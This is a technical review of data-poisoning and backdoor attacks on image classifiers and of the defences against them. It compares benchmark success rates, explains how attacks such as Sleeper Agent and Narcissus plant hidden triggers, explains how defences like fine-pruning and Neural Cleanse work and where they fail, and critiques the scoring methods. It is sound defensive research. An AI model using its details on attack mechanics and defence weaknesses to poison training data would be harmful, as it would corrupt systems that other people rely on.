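The extractors and the networks trained from scratch are trained with SGD, random crops and flips. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255, and backdoors may use any 5×5 patch. Each score comes from 100 trials with randomly chosen targets, base classes and base images, which are the same for every attack. The black-box score for transfer learning is the average over the two unfamiliar networks. The benchmark uses a small number of networks so that laboratories with modest computing resources can run it.

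TinyImageNet has larger images and 200 classes. For transfer learning, the feature extractors are trained on its first 100 classes. For training from scratch, the victim is a VGG16 trained on all 200, and each attack gets only 25 trials.

### The ranking

These are the success rates in per cent:

| | CIFAR-10 transfer, white-box | CIFAR-10 transfer, black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet transfer, white-box | TinyImageNet transfer, black-box | TinyImageNet from scratch |
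| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 1.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Some of the low scores may not be due to poisoning. A ResNet-18 in the CIFAR-10 transfer test classifies about 80% of clean test images correctly. If its errors are spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, it will put about 2% of targets in the attacker's class without any poisoning. The clean-label backdoor's white-box score of 5% is not clearly above that. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the same calculation gives about 0.6%, so most of the from-scratch scores around 1% are close to what an unpoisoned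 network would produce.

Bullseye Polytope is well ahead in white-box transfer learning, beating convex polytope on CIFAR-10 by 52 points, or almost nine standard errors. The tight pixel limit (ε = 8/255) probably contributes to the gap. Under this limit, a single poison often can't reach the target in feature space, which hurts feature collision. Bullseye Polytope needs only the average of the 25 poisons to reach it, so their individual errors can cancel out. Convex polytope also uses an average, but it can give most of the weight to a few poisons, so the others contribute little.

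That advantage depends on the attacker knowing the feature extractor. Against the unfamiliar networks, Bullseye Polytope succeeds 8.5% of the time, about the same as the hidden-trigger backdoor's 9.5%. The poisons' features average to the target's in the attacker's ResNet-18, but a VGG11 computes different features, so their average no longer matches the target's.

An attack can become much less effective even when the victim uses the same architecture as the attacker. An earlier version of the benchmark included a second ResNet-18, also pre-trained on CIFAR-100 but with different weights. With 250 poisons, feature collision succeeded 93% of the time on the attacker's own network, 27% on the second ResNet-18 and 17% on the other architectures. Most of the drop in success therefore came from not knowing the weights.

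Bullseye Polytope's black-box score may also understate how well the attack works. Aghakhani and colleagues designed it to make poisons on many substitute networks at once, but the attacker has only one in this test. In the earlier version of the benchmark, using several networks raised convex polytope's black-box score from 4.5% to 12.5%, a difference of almost three standard errors. Bullseye Polytope might gain as much, although it wasn't part of that comparison.

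Witches' Brew ranks first on CIFAR-10 when the victim trains from scratch, as expected from how it works. The collision and polytope attacks rely on features that don't exist until the victim has trained, while Witches' Brew acts on the training steps.

On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope scored 44% against 32% for Witches' Brew, even though it was not designed for training from scratch and reached only 2.3% on CIFAR-10. Part of the reason may be the larger budget, which lets the attacker poison half of the base class instead of a tenth. The network is also much less accurate, at about 59% on clean images, so its boundaries between classes may be easier to move. No test has isolated either explanation.

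Aghakhani and colleagues describe the TinyImageNet result as a 12-point win over Witches' Brew. Their attack succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%) and Witches' Brew in 8 of 25 (32%). The standard errors are 9.9 and 9.3 points, which gives the difference a standard error of 13.6. The gap is smaller than that, so it doesn't show which attack is better. If the true rates were 44% and 32%, the expected gap would reach two standard errors with about 125 independent trials per attack.

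The order of feature collision and convex polytope also reverses between datasets. Convex polytope scores higher on CIFAR-10, but feature collision leads on TinyImageNet by 49% to 14%, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The attacker has 250 poisons on TinyImageNet, and feature collision gained the most of any attack from extra poisons on CIFAR-10.

### Errors and conflicting scores

Several published numbers conflict. The largest conflict concerns feature collision in the black-box TinyImageNet test, where the paper reports 2% and the project website of Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reports 32%. The lower figure is more plausible because no other attack in that column exceeds 10.5%, and the appendix lists the 2% with a standard error of 5 points, the value the researchers use when an attack has fewer than five successes.

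The appendix also gives lower CIFAR-10 transfer scores for four attacks:

| | White-box, main results | White-box, appendix | Black-box, main results | Black-box, appendix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 22% | 16% | 7% | 3.5% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 24% | 7% | 4.5% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 3% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 2% | 9.5% | 4% |

The appendix figures match those in the earlier version of the paper, so the researchers may have updated only the main results. Bullseye Polytope is far ahead in the white-box test with either set of figures. But in the appendix, both backdoor attacks have success rates near the 2% to 3% expected from an unpoisoned network, so it is unclear whether the hidden-trigger attack works here at all.

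Two smaller errors don't affect any conclusion. The hidden-trigger backdoor scored 0%, 4% and 1% on the three networks trained from scratch. These average 1.7%, but the paper and the website both list 2.67%. The website also lists VGG11 as the TinyImageNet victim, while the paper lists VGG16.

The website requires new entrants to publish all 100 batches of poisons so that others can check a score without regenerating the poisons. If the original batches were also public, someone could settle whether the figure is 2% or 32% by retraining the victims.

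### Fine-tuning the whole network

The current benchmark freezes the feature extractor in its transfer-learning test. Many developers fine-tune every layer instead, and the earlier version tested that too. With 250 poisons in 2,500 images, the success rate of feature collision fell from 93% with a frozen extractor to 32% with full fine-tuning, and that of convex polytope fell from 49% to 15%. Both drops are more than five standard errors.

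This comparison had been missing since at least 2018, when a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS called the feature collision paper's claims about the two kinds of training "too speculative". The paper had not compared the two under matching conditions, and the reviewer wanted a controlled experiment on a dataset such as CIFAR. The Maryland results support the paper's claim that retraining all the layers makes the attack harder. They also show that the attack can still succeed about a third of the time if the attacker knows the starting network and controls a tenth of the data.

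### Does a standard test punish attacks built for something else?

An attack can do badly in a shared test because the test's conditions don't suit it. The clean-label backdoor succeeded 86% of the time in a re-creation of its original test but about 1% of the time in the benchmark, although both used 500 poisons in 50,000 images and trained the model from scratch. The benchmark result alone doesn't show that the attack works well when the poisons are allowed to be more visible.

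Schwarzschild and colleagues answer that the original settings were the unrealistic ones. SGD is the dominant optimiser for image networks, augmentation is standard practice, and few victims would choose an AlexNet variant today. An attack that fails under those conditions poses little threat to an ordinary developer, even if it worked in the paper that introduced it.

This answer is convincing for the optimiser, the augmentation and the network, because the victim chooses those and the attacker has to accept them. It is weaker for the rules that restrict the attacker, because a real attacker doesn't have to stay within the pixel limit of 8/255 or prepare poisons on a single network. For the clean-label backdoor, the pixel limit matters most, since tightening it was enough by itself to cut the success rate from 86% to 10%. A tester can address this by reporting a second score in which the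 victim trains in the standard way but the attacker gets the budget and substitute networks that the original paper assumed.

### Later attacks on networks trained from scratch

In the 2021 scores, both backdoors had little or no effect on a victim who trains from scratch. Newer backdoors have been far more effective in this setting.

Sleeper Agent, the gradient-matching backdoor, came out the same year. Souri and colleagues compared it with the two older backdoors on the benchmark's three architectures, using the same class pairs for each attack and 500 poisons in CIFAR-10. Sleeper Agent succeeded on 80% of triggered images on average, against about 4% for each of the others. The test allowed pixel changes of 16/255, twice the Maryland limit. At 8/255, Sleeper Agent's success rate on a ResNet-18 was 37%, still far above the older backdoors' scores.

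Much of the improvement came from anticipating how the victim would train. Gradient matching with the patch at random positions succeeded 34% of the time on a ResNet-18. Retraining the attacker's network on the poisoned data while making the poisons raised the success rate to 59%, because the poisons then suited a network that had already learned from them. Adding a third step, choosing base images with large gradients because they affect training most, raised the rate to 85%.

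Sleeper Agent is still less effective on unfamiliar networks. Poisons made on one ResNet-18 succeeded about 30% of the time on the other two architectures. When Souri and colleagues made the poisons on a group of networks that excluded the victim's architecture, the average success rate was 54%. The attack also reached 44% on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with 0.05% of the images poisoned. Results varied widely between class pairs, so any single attack may succeed much more or less often than these averages.

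*Narcissus* reports a more demanding comparison in which only 0.05% of the training data is poisoned. The victim is a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with standard augmentation.

| | CIFAR-10, 25 poisons | TinyImageNet, 50 poisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narcissus | 97% | 86% |
| Sleeper Agent | 6% | 4% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 5% | 3% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 3% | 2% |
| BadNets with wrong labels | 88% | 0.4% |

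Sleeper Agent's 6% is consistent with its earlier 80%, because the attacker now has a twentieth as many poisons. Souri and colleagues' tests show a similar decline, from 85% with 500 poisons to 25% with 50. Having few poisons weakens Narcissus much less, because its trigger already resembles the target class to a network.

The Narcissus scores can't be added to the Maryland table. The attack changes pixels by up to 16/255 in training and makes the trigger three times stronger at test time, up to 48/255 across the whole image. The Maryland rules allow only a 5×5 patch. The *Narcissus* experiments also used one fixed target class per dataset and three repetitions, while the Maryland benchmark draws new classes in each of 100 trials. An updated benchmark would need to include both newer attacks, vary the target class and have a separate category for triggers that cover the whole image.

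## Pairing many attacks with many defences

The victim models in the last section had no defence beyond ordinary training. Testers can see which attacks still work against a defence by running every attack against every defence and recording the results in a grid. BackdoorBench does this for image classifiers on a large scale.

### The grid and its gaps

Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defences at five poisoning rates (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%), on four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet) and four networks. The networks were a ResNet, a VGG19, the newer ConvNeXt, and a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Testing every combination would take 12 × 16 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 15,360 evaluations. They report 11,492, so about a quarter are missing.

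The paper doesn't list the 3,868 missing cells, but two limits account for about 2,250 of them. The first is that clean-label attacks can poison only the attacker's target class, which makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, about 2% of GTSRB on average and 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet, so they can't reach the higher poisoning rates on those datasets. This rules out about 900 cells for the two best-known clean-label attacks, SIG and the clean-label backdoor. The second is that three pruning defences need batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals, and the standard ConvNeXt and ViT don't have them. This rules out 1,440 cells, a few of which the first limit already excludes. The remaining missing cells may be runs that failed or needed too much compute.

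These gaps affect the averages. A pruning defence that runs only on the ResNet and the VGG19 has an average over two networks, while plain fine-tuning has one over four. Comparisons between two defences should therefore use only the cells that both have.

The first version of the benchmark probably had gaps too. Wu and colleagues reported 8,000 evaluations in 2022, which is the number of possible combinations of eight attacks, nine defences plus an undefended run, five rates, four datasets and five networks. But Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, give no results for two of the defences on one of the networks. The 8,000 therefore seems to count all planned combinations, including some without results.

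The grid also covers only part of the software, with 12 of the 20 attacks and 16 of the 32 defences that were in the code by July 2024. Wu and colleagues had already reported the same 11,492 evaluations in January 2024, when the code had 16 attacks and 27 defences, so the later additions can't be in the grid. The four attacks they added include Adap-Blend and BELT, which researchers designed to get past existing defences, so the grid leaves out some of the hardest tests.

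The BackdoorBench website advertises a continuously updated leaderboard, but Wu and colleagues still reported 11,492 evaluations in the journal version of August 2025. In November 2025 the BackdoorBench code repository listed 16 attacks and 28 defences, fewer than the paper reports. Other teams have extended the approach to new kinds of model. For example, *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a separate benchmark for diffusion models, which generate images.

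In the 2022 tests, Wu and colleagues kept each defence's settings fixed throughout. They took the settings from the original papers where possible and otherwise looked for values that reproduced the published results. Tuning every cell separately would have taken an enormous amount of computation, and it would have overstated how well the defences work, because a real defender doesn't know which attack to tune for. But with fixed settings, some defences may score below their best, especially the pruning methods, whose results depend heavily on their settings. The tests also used a single random seed per cell, so a pattern across many cells is much better evidence than any one score.

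It is less clear whether the victim models were trained with augmentation. The 2022 paper rules it out, but the 2024 paper suggests that augmentation made the models learn the BadNets backdoor more slowly. The ResNet's 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 also suggests augmentation, since a similar network in Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests reached about that level only with it.

### How the defences work

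Most of the defences fall into five families. Suppose the sign company's model classifies any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign.

The simplest remedy is to fine-tune the model on clean pictures. BackdoorBench allows 5% of the training data for this, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. None of them pairs a sticker with the label "speed limit", so the model may gradually lose the connection. Neural attention distillation (NAD) first fine-tunes a copy of the model for ten epochs to use as a teacher. It then fine-tunes the original model, penalising it when its inner layers respond to different parts of a picture than the teacher's do. If the teacher has stopped responding to stickers, the penalty pushes the original model to stop too.

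Pruning deletes the neurons that seem to be involved in the backdoor. Fine-pruning assumes that these neurons are inactive on clean pictures. The defender runs clean pictures through the network, deletes the least active neurons until clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount, and then fine-tunes the model to recover the lost accuracy. In adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), the defender instead searches for small changes to the neurons' weights that make the model misclassify clean pictures. Neurons involved in a backdoor are unusually sensitive to such changes, so the defender deletes the most sensitive ones.

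Filtering removes suspicious training examples. In activation clustering, the defender trains a model on the suspect data, records how the model represents each image internally, and splits the images under each label into two clusters. The images labelled "speed limit" include real speed-limit signs and stop signs with stickers. The model represents the two kinds differently, so they form separate clusters, and the defender discards the smaller cluster and retrains from scratch. Spectral signatures, a similar method, finds the main direction in which the representations under one label vary and removes the images that lie furthest along it.

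Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign pictures of all the other classes to that class. Making the model read any sign as a "yield" sign should take a large patch, but for "speed limit" something like the sticker is enough because of the backdoor. The defender flags a class if its patch is abnormally small compared with the median, then pastes that patch on some clean pictures, keeps their true labels and fine-tunes the model on them.

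The last family of defences changes the training itself. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) relies on the observation that networks often learn a trigger faster than they learn real objects. After 20 epochs, the defender sets aside the 1% of images that the network has learned fastest, trains on the rest, and then trains the network to misclassify the images set aside. This fails if the network learns the poisons slowly, and Wu and colleagues found cases in which it learned BadNets poisons more slowly than clean images. Decoupling-based defence (DBD) first trains the feature extractor without labels, so that false labels cannot make it represent stickered stop signs like speed-limit signs. The defender then trains a classifier on top, removes the labels from the images it fits worst, and continues training on all the images.

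### Results at a 5% poisoning rate

On the ResNet with 5% of the data poisoned, most defences reduced the attacks' success without much loss of clean accuracy. The defence effectiveness rate (DER) combines the drop in attack success rate (ASR) with the drop in clean accuracy. Most defences got a high DER against BadNets but a low DER on all four datasets against Blended, an attack from the same year.

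The triggers may explain the difference. BadNets uses a 3×3-pixel white square, the kind of small patch that Neural Cleanse searches for. Blended overlays a faint Hello Kitty picture on the whole image, which no small patch can reproduce. Wu and colleagues also suggest that BadNets creates a path of very strong activations through the network, which should make its neurons easier to find and prune. Whatever the reason, BadNets alone is an easy test for a new defence.

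Most defences had a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet than on the other datasets. Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers need to test defences on larger datasets, but Tiny ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in several ways. It has more classes and larger pictures, and even an unpoisoned ResNet often misclassifies them. The clean sample also contains just 25 pictures per class, compared with 250 for CIFAR-10. The small sample can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-100 also provides 25 per class and did not show the same drop. In the 2022 tests, however, ABL worked very well on Tiny ImageNet against all eight attacks, and the results of activation clustering and spectral signatures changed relatively little between datasets.

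More classes make the true label harder to recover, as the robust accuracy results showed, but they can also weaken the attack. Pang and colleagues found that BadNets, with the same trigger size and transparency, succeeded 72% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 65% on CIFAR-100.

### Why more poison can make a backdoor easier to remove

Wu and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, most defences that filter examples, including activation clustering, spectral signatures and DBD, were worse at removing a backdoor when the attacker had poisoned more data. When there are more poisoned examples, a filter is likely to miss more of them.

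Activation clustering has a further problem at high poisoning rates, because it assumes the poisons are the smaller cluster. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so at a 10% rate a dirty-label attacker adds as many poisons to the target class as it has genuine images. On CIFAR-100 at 5%, the target class has 2,500 poisons and 500 genuine images, so a defender who discards the smaller cluster would throw away the genuine images.

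Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse behaved differently. As the poisoning rate increased, the ASR left after these defences first rose and then fell sharply. They often failed at middle rates such as 5% but succeeded at 10%. ABL and ANP also did better at 10% than at 5% against some attacks. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that more poison makes the differences between poisoned and clean examples larger, and the defences exploit those differences. They give this evidence from CIFAR-10:

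| Defence and attack | Measurement | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning against the clean-label backdoor | Poisoned model's accuracy on the clean fine-tuning images | 99% | 92% |
| ABL against the clean-label backdoor | Poisons among the 500 isolated images | 0 | 500 |
| ANP against SIG | Neurons pruned | 328 | 466 |

The first row matters because fine-tuning changes a model only in response to its errors. At 5%, the model already classifies almost all the clean images correctly, so fine-tuning barely changes the weights and the backdoor survives. At 10%, the model makes more errors, and the larger weight changes that correct them also disrupt the backdoor.

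In the second row, at a 5% poisoning rate, ABL found fewer poisons than chance would have. A random draw of 500 images would have contained about 25 poisons, but the 500 that ABL isolated contained none, so the network must have learned many clean images faster than the poisons. ABL then trained the network to misclassify those 500 clean images, which did not remove the backdoor.

However, all three rows come from clean-label attacks, and the attacker's class is exactly 10% of the data in CIFAR-10. At a 10% poisoning rate, the attacker has therefore poisoned every image in that class. If the class is "airplane", the model never sees a clean airplane in training and may fail to recognise one later. Misclassifying most clean airplanes would be enough to lower accuracy from 99% to 92%. Fine-tuning then has a lot to correct, but for a reason that doesn't apply to dirty-label attacks such as BadNets,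 so the table is weak evidence for the general explanation.

The pattern extends beyond clean-label attacks. In the supplementary tests, the ASR of BadNets after NAD also rose and then fell on a VGG-19 and a MobileNetV3, although it kept rising on a DenseNet-161. Wu and colleagues also repeated the ResNet experiments with five random seeds and got nearly the same trends. Neural Cleanse varied a lot between seeds because its first step, detecting the backdoor, is unreliable. The ASR dropped a long way when detection succeeded and stayed high otherwise, so an average over seeds would reflect neither outcome.

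A defence tested only with 10% of the data poisoned may look better than it is. At 5%, the attacker needs half as many poisoned samples, and the defence may work less well. Low rates are also more realistic for scraped datasets. Testers should run a defence at several rates and report the rate at which it does worst.

At low rates, the ASR also depends more on which images the attacker poisons. Wu and colleagues compared random choice with three strategies based on an unpoisoned model's predictions. At 1%, random images and images on which the model was nearly tied between two classes generally gave a higher ASR than images with the least confident or most uncertain predictions. Defences compared at 1% should therefore be tested on the same poisoned images. BackdoorBench makes this possible by publishing its poisoned datasets.

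### How TrojanZoo's results compare

Pang and colleagues ran eight attacks against 12 of TrojanZoo's 14 defences and averaged each result over ten backdoored models. They left out defences that clean the training data because, in TrojanZoo, the victim builds a model on a malicious feature extractor. They did include activation clustering and spectral signatures, but used them to check incoming images, so the results for these two defences aren't comparable with BackdoorBench's.

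The table shows by how many percentage points five defences reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, BadNets succeeded 93% of the time, and Latent Backdoor and IMC succeeded 100% of the time. BackdoorBench doesn't include Latent Backdoor, which is designed to survive fine-tuning, or IMC, which optimises the trigger and the model together.

| Defence | BadNets | Latent Backdoor | IMC | Clean accuracy lost |
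| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging predictions over noisy copies of the picture | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | under 1 |
| Shrinking and re-enlarging the picture | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 4–5 |
| Redrawing the picture with an autoencoder | 6 | 43 | 16 | 11–12 |
| Fine-pruning | 83 | 28 | 27 | under 1 |
| Adversarial retraining | 83 | 90 | 90 | 11 |

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress images and reproduce them, and adversarial retraining means training the model on deliberately altered images. Pang and colleagues describe both methods as effective against all the attacks, but in their own results the autoencoder lowered BadNets' success rate by only 6 points.

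TrojanZoo concludes that defences have to trade accuracy for protection, whereas Wu and colleagues found in BackdoorBench that most defences reduce accuracy only a little. The two findings are compatible, because the accuracy losses in TrojanZoo come mostly from methods that BackdoorBench doesn't include. Fine-pruning is in both benchmarks and lowers accuracy very little in TrojanZoo.

The choice of attack can also change which defence scores higher. If we convert the table to BackdoorBench's DER score, fine-pruning gets 0.91 against BadNets and adversarial retraining gets 0.86. Against IMC, fine-pruning drops to 0.63 and adversarial retraining rises to 0.89. Pang and colleagues say fine-pruning is weak against Latent Backdoor and IMC because these attacks involve all the neurons, so deleting the idle ones doesn't remove the backdoor.

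A filter called STRIP shows the opposite pattern. It mixes each incoming picture with clean ones and raises an alarm if the prediction hardly changes, since a strong trigger still determines the prediction after mixing. With false alarms fixed at 5%, STRIP caught 99% of IMC's triggered pictures and 91% of Latent Backdoor's, but only 7% of BadNets', which is barely better than chance. A company could combine fine-pruning with STRIP to cover all three attacks. Pang and colleagues recommend research on such combinations but did not test this one.

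STRIP also takes about 0.18 seconds per picture. Pang and colleagues call this negligible, but a service that reads a million signs a day would need about 50 hours of computing a day on the graphics card they used.

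## Moving a defence to new datasets and model architectures

The images in BackdoorBench's grid are at most 64 pixels wide. A company that uses full-size photographs or a different kind of network needs to know whether a defence will still work. Abad and colleagues reviewed how 183 papers had tested their defences, then ran 16 defences on datasets of increasing difficulty.

### What 183 papers tested

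The papers date from 2018 to 2025. All but two come from nine leading conferences, five in AI and four in security. The exceptions are STRIP and fine-pruning, which Abad and colleagues added because other researchers often use them for comparison.

Most papers tested a defence on three datasets, with one to three kinds of network and one to five attacks. Over 73% used MNIST (small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNets were the most common networks, and BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks. Few papers tried clean-label attacks. The review dates SIG, the newest of the five most common attacks, to 2021 and cites a different paper for it. SIG is from 2019, so the usual tests are probably older than the review suggests.

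About 80% of the 183 papers came with code, but only 9 measured how hard the attack was to notice. Few reported running times or results on clean models.

Two of the review's summaries overstate its findings. Its conclusion says that 73% of the papers used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, which can't be right if most used three datasets. Its introduction says that tests against an attacker who knows the defence are almost non-existent, but the review found such tests in 58% of the papers.

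### Which attacks worked without a defence

Abad and colleagues ran their own experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121), which slide small filters across a picture, and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the data and also ran the defences on clean data.

The paper gives the number of defences as 16 in some places and 15 in others, perhaps because I-BAU and BAN share a row in its list of 16. Thirteen of the 16 are meant to stop an attack from working. The other three, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN, were used only to detect backdoored models.

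The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, a dirty-label attack whose trigger is a pattern computed to mislead a network on any picture. These are their success rates without a defence, averaged over the four networks:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 100% | 98% | 81% |
| Blended | 100% | 59% | 88% |
| WaNet | 78% | 43% | 54% |
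| AdvDoor | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Narcissus | 0.1% | 69% | 0.9% |

AdvDoor and Narcissus failed on both MNIST and ImageNet-1K. Narcissus can poison only the attacker's class, which is 0.1% of ImageNet-1K. The paper doesn't explain why AdvDoor failed there after succeeding almost every time on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet-1K results therefore cover only three attacks, all of them dirty-label.

On CIFAR-100, BadNets succeeded 98% of the time without a defence and 94% of the time with a defence called incompatibility clustering. Abad and colleagues take the 94% as a sign that a defence can fail against a simple attack. But this defence had little effect on BadNets, and when a defence has no effect, the attack that was strongest without it will always have the highest success rate.

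### Which defences kept the model accurate

On MNIST, PDB and NAD did best. PDB, which plants the defender's own backdoor during training to counter the attacker's, left an attack success rate (ASR) below 10%, with clean accuracy of about 99%. NAD left an ASR of roughly 10% to 18%, with accuracy between 92% and 99%.

The next table covers 11 defences on the two harder datasets with 1% of the data poisoned. The top row averages results over all poisoning rates and the attacks that worked.

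| | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 74% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| PDB | 37% | 65% | did not finish | did not finish |
| NAD | 33% | 65% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 18% | 55% | 3% | 15% |
| I-BAU | 25% | 40% | 1% | 2% |
| CBD | 46% | 60% | 28% | 33% |
| MetaSift | 23% | 12% | 0.2% | 71% |
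| AIBD | 0.1% | 3% | did not finish | did not finish |
| BadExpert | 74% | 82% | 57% | 77% |
| Spectral signatures | 64% | 58% | 85% | 16% |
| Scale-Up | 62% | 63% | 85% | 20% |
| Incompatibility clustering | 66% | 69% | did not finish | did not finish |

On CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD offered the best compromise, but they only halved the average ASR and lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Both defences brought the ASR to 1% or less against patches and overlays, but mostly failed to stop Narcissus.

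Narcissus also distorts the comparison between poisoning rates. As a clean-label attack, it can't reach 5% on CIFAR-100, so the averages at that rate leave out one of the hardest attacks. This makes backdoors look easier to remove when there is more poison. When the rate rose from 1% to 5%, the average ASR fell from 33% to 21% after NAD and from 37% to 22% after PDB.

On ImageNet-1K, NAD's accuracy is 0.1%, which is what a model scores if it gives the same answer to every picture in a test with 1,000 equal classes. Such a model's ASR is 100% if that answer is the attacker's class and 0% otherwise, so NAD's ASR of 50% probably means that half of the ruined models gave the attacker's class every time. NAD's ASR was also 50% when none of the data was poisoned, so a backdoor can't be the reason.

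BadExpert, which filters incoming images, has higher accuracy than the undefended models. Its score may count only the images it accepts, or its average may leave out failed runs.

### How far to credit MetaSift

MetaSift was the only defence that removed the backdoors from ImageNet-1K models and kept the models accurate. On CIFAR-100, models defended with MetaSift had about 12% accuracy, even with no poison in the data. It would be odd for a defence to work so well on the hardest dataset and ruin models on an easier one.

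In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) designed MetaSift to pick out a small clean subset of a poisoned dataset, not to produce a finished model. The defender then passes the subset to another defence, such as I-BAU. The subset has to be very clean. I-BAU cut the ASR of BadNets to 13% when it had 1,000 clean traffic-sign pictures, but the ASR was 82% when eight of the 1,000 were poisoned. Zeng and colleagues report that MetaSift's subsets contained no poisons under a wide range of attacks.

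Abad and colleagues don't explain how they turned the subset into a defended model. They may have trained on the subset alone. On CIFAR-100, a network that starts from random weights would learn little from so few pictures, which fits the 12%. On ImageNet-1K, the 71% matches the undefended accuracy, but a small subset could hardly teach a network that much from scratch. That accuracy would make sense if the networks had started from weights already trained on clean ImageNet-1K pictures. In that case, the clean starting weights, more than the sifting, would have kept the backdoor out.

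The CIFAR-100 results also cast doubt on the sifting itself. The ASR rose from 8% with 0.5% of the data poisoned to 68% with 20% poisoned, which suggests that poisoned samples were getting into the subset. MetaSift's ImageNet-1K result is worth following up, but someone needs to repeat it with a stated starting point and an effective clean-label attack before a company relies on it.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

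*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) states that defences that work well on convolutional networks are significantly weaker on vision transformers. Some of Abad and colleagues' results support this. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace, which lures the backdoor into one part of the network and then replaces that part, left an attack success rate of about 7% on DenseNet-121 but about 51% on ViT-B/16. On MNIST, many defences preserved the convolutional networks' accuracy but badly damaged the transformer's.

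The architecture may not be the only cause, because the transformer had probably been pre-trained. Without a defence, it scored 91% on clean CIFAR-100 images, against 72% to 79% for the other networks. Vision transformers normally reach that level only after pre-training on a much larger dataset.

Pre-training can change how a backdoor forms. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhu group that developed convex polytope) compared how a ResNet-18 represents BadNets poisons with and without pre-training. The poisons formed a fairly separate cluster in the pre-trained network but were mixed in with clean pictures in the network trained from scratch. A fair comparison of architectures would therefore pre-train all the networks or none of them.

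### A score for consistency between datasets

MADS, the consistency score that Abad and colleagues propose, stands for mean absolute difference score. For each experiment, meaning one combination of attack, network and poisoning rate, they average the ASR over the datasets and measure how far each dataset is from that average:

MADS = average of |ASR on one dataset − mean ASR over all datasets|

They then average over all experiments. A lower score means more consistent results. Here is the calculation for three imaginary defences in a single experiment:

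| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K | Mean | MADS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works on two datasets | 5% | 10% | 60% | 25% | (20 + 15 + 35) / 3 = 23.3 |
| Does nothing | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Ruins every model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The only useful defence gets the worst score, and this happened in the real results too. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had scores near zero, but the first two left very inaccurate models on ImageNet-1K and PDB produced no results there. Abad and colleagues point this out themselves. PDB's score presumably compares only its results on MNIST and CIFAR-100, so leaving out the hardest test improved it.

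MADS also depends on how strong the attack is on each dataset. Without a defence, Blended's average success rates were 100%, 59% and 88%, which already give a MADS of about 15.

It would be more useful to report each defence's highest ASR across the datasets, with a fixed limit on lost accuracy, such as 3 points. A defence that exceeds the limit or doesn't finish running on a dataset would count as having failed on it.

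### Default settings or tuned ones

Abad and colleagues used the default settings in each defence's official code, which they consider the only fair and realistic choice, but they acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are.

How much that matters depends on how a defence failed. A company that applied NAD and ended up with an accuracy of 0.1% would notice at once, because measuring accuracy takes only clean pictures, and it could then try a lower learning rate. NAD's collapse on ImageNet-1K is therefore weak evidence about what NAD can do. If a backdoor survives, however, a company that doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, so it can't tune the defence to lower it. BadExpert left accurate models with working backdoors, so a user would have had no reason to change its settings.

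Researchers who introduce a defence can tune it with information that users don't have. The defence from Zhu and colleagues adds a small side branch to the network, steers the backdoor into that branch during training and then removes the branch. A setting, α, controls how strongly training pushes the side branch and the main network apart. The researchers chose α by watching the ASR of known attacks, and the best value differed between datasets. A constant value of 1 worked on CIFAR-10, but the defence failed on GTSRB until α reached 2, so they started at 2 and lowered it to 1 over the first 50 epochs.

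The size of the side branch matters even more against some attacks. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut WaNet's ASR to 1.3% with two blocks of layers, but the ASR was 82% with one block and 80% with three. Zhu and colleagues' rule for choosing the size from the network's structure gives two blocks here. They also suggest adjusting the branch when new attacks appear, but a user would have to know about the attack to do that.

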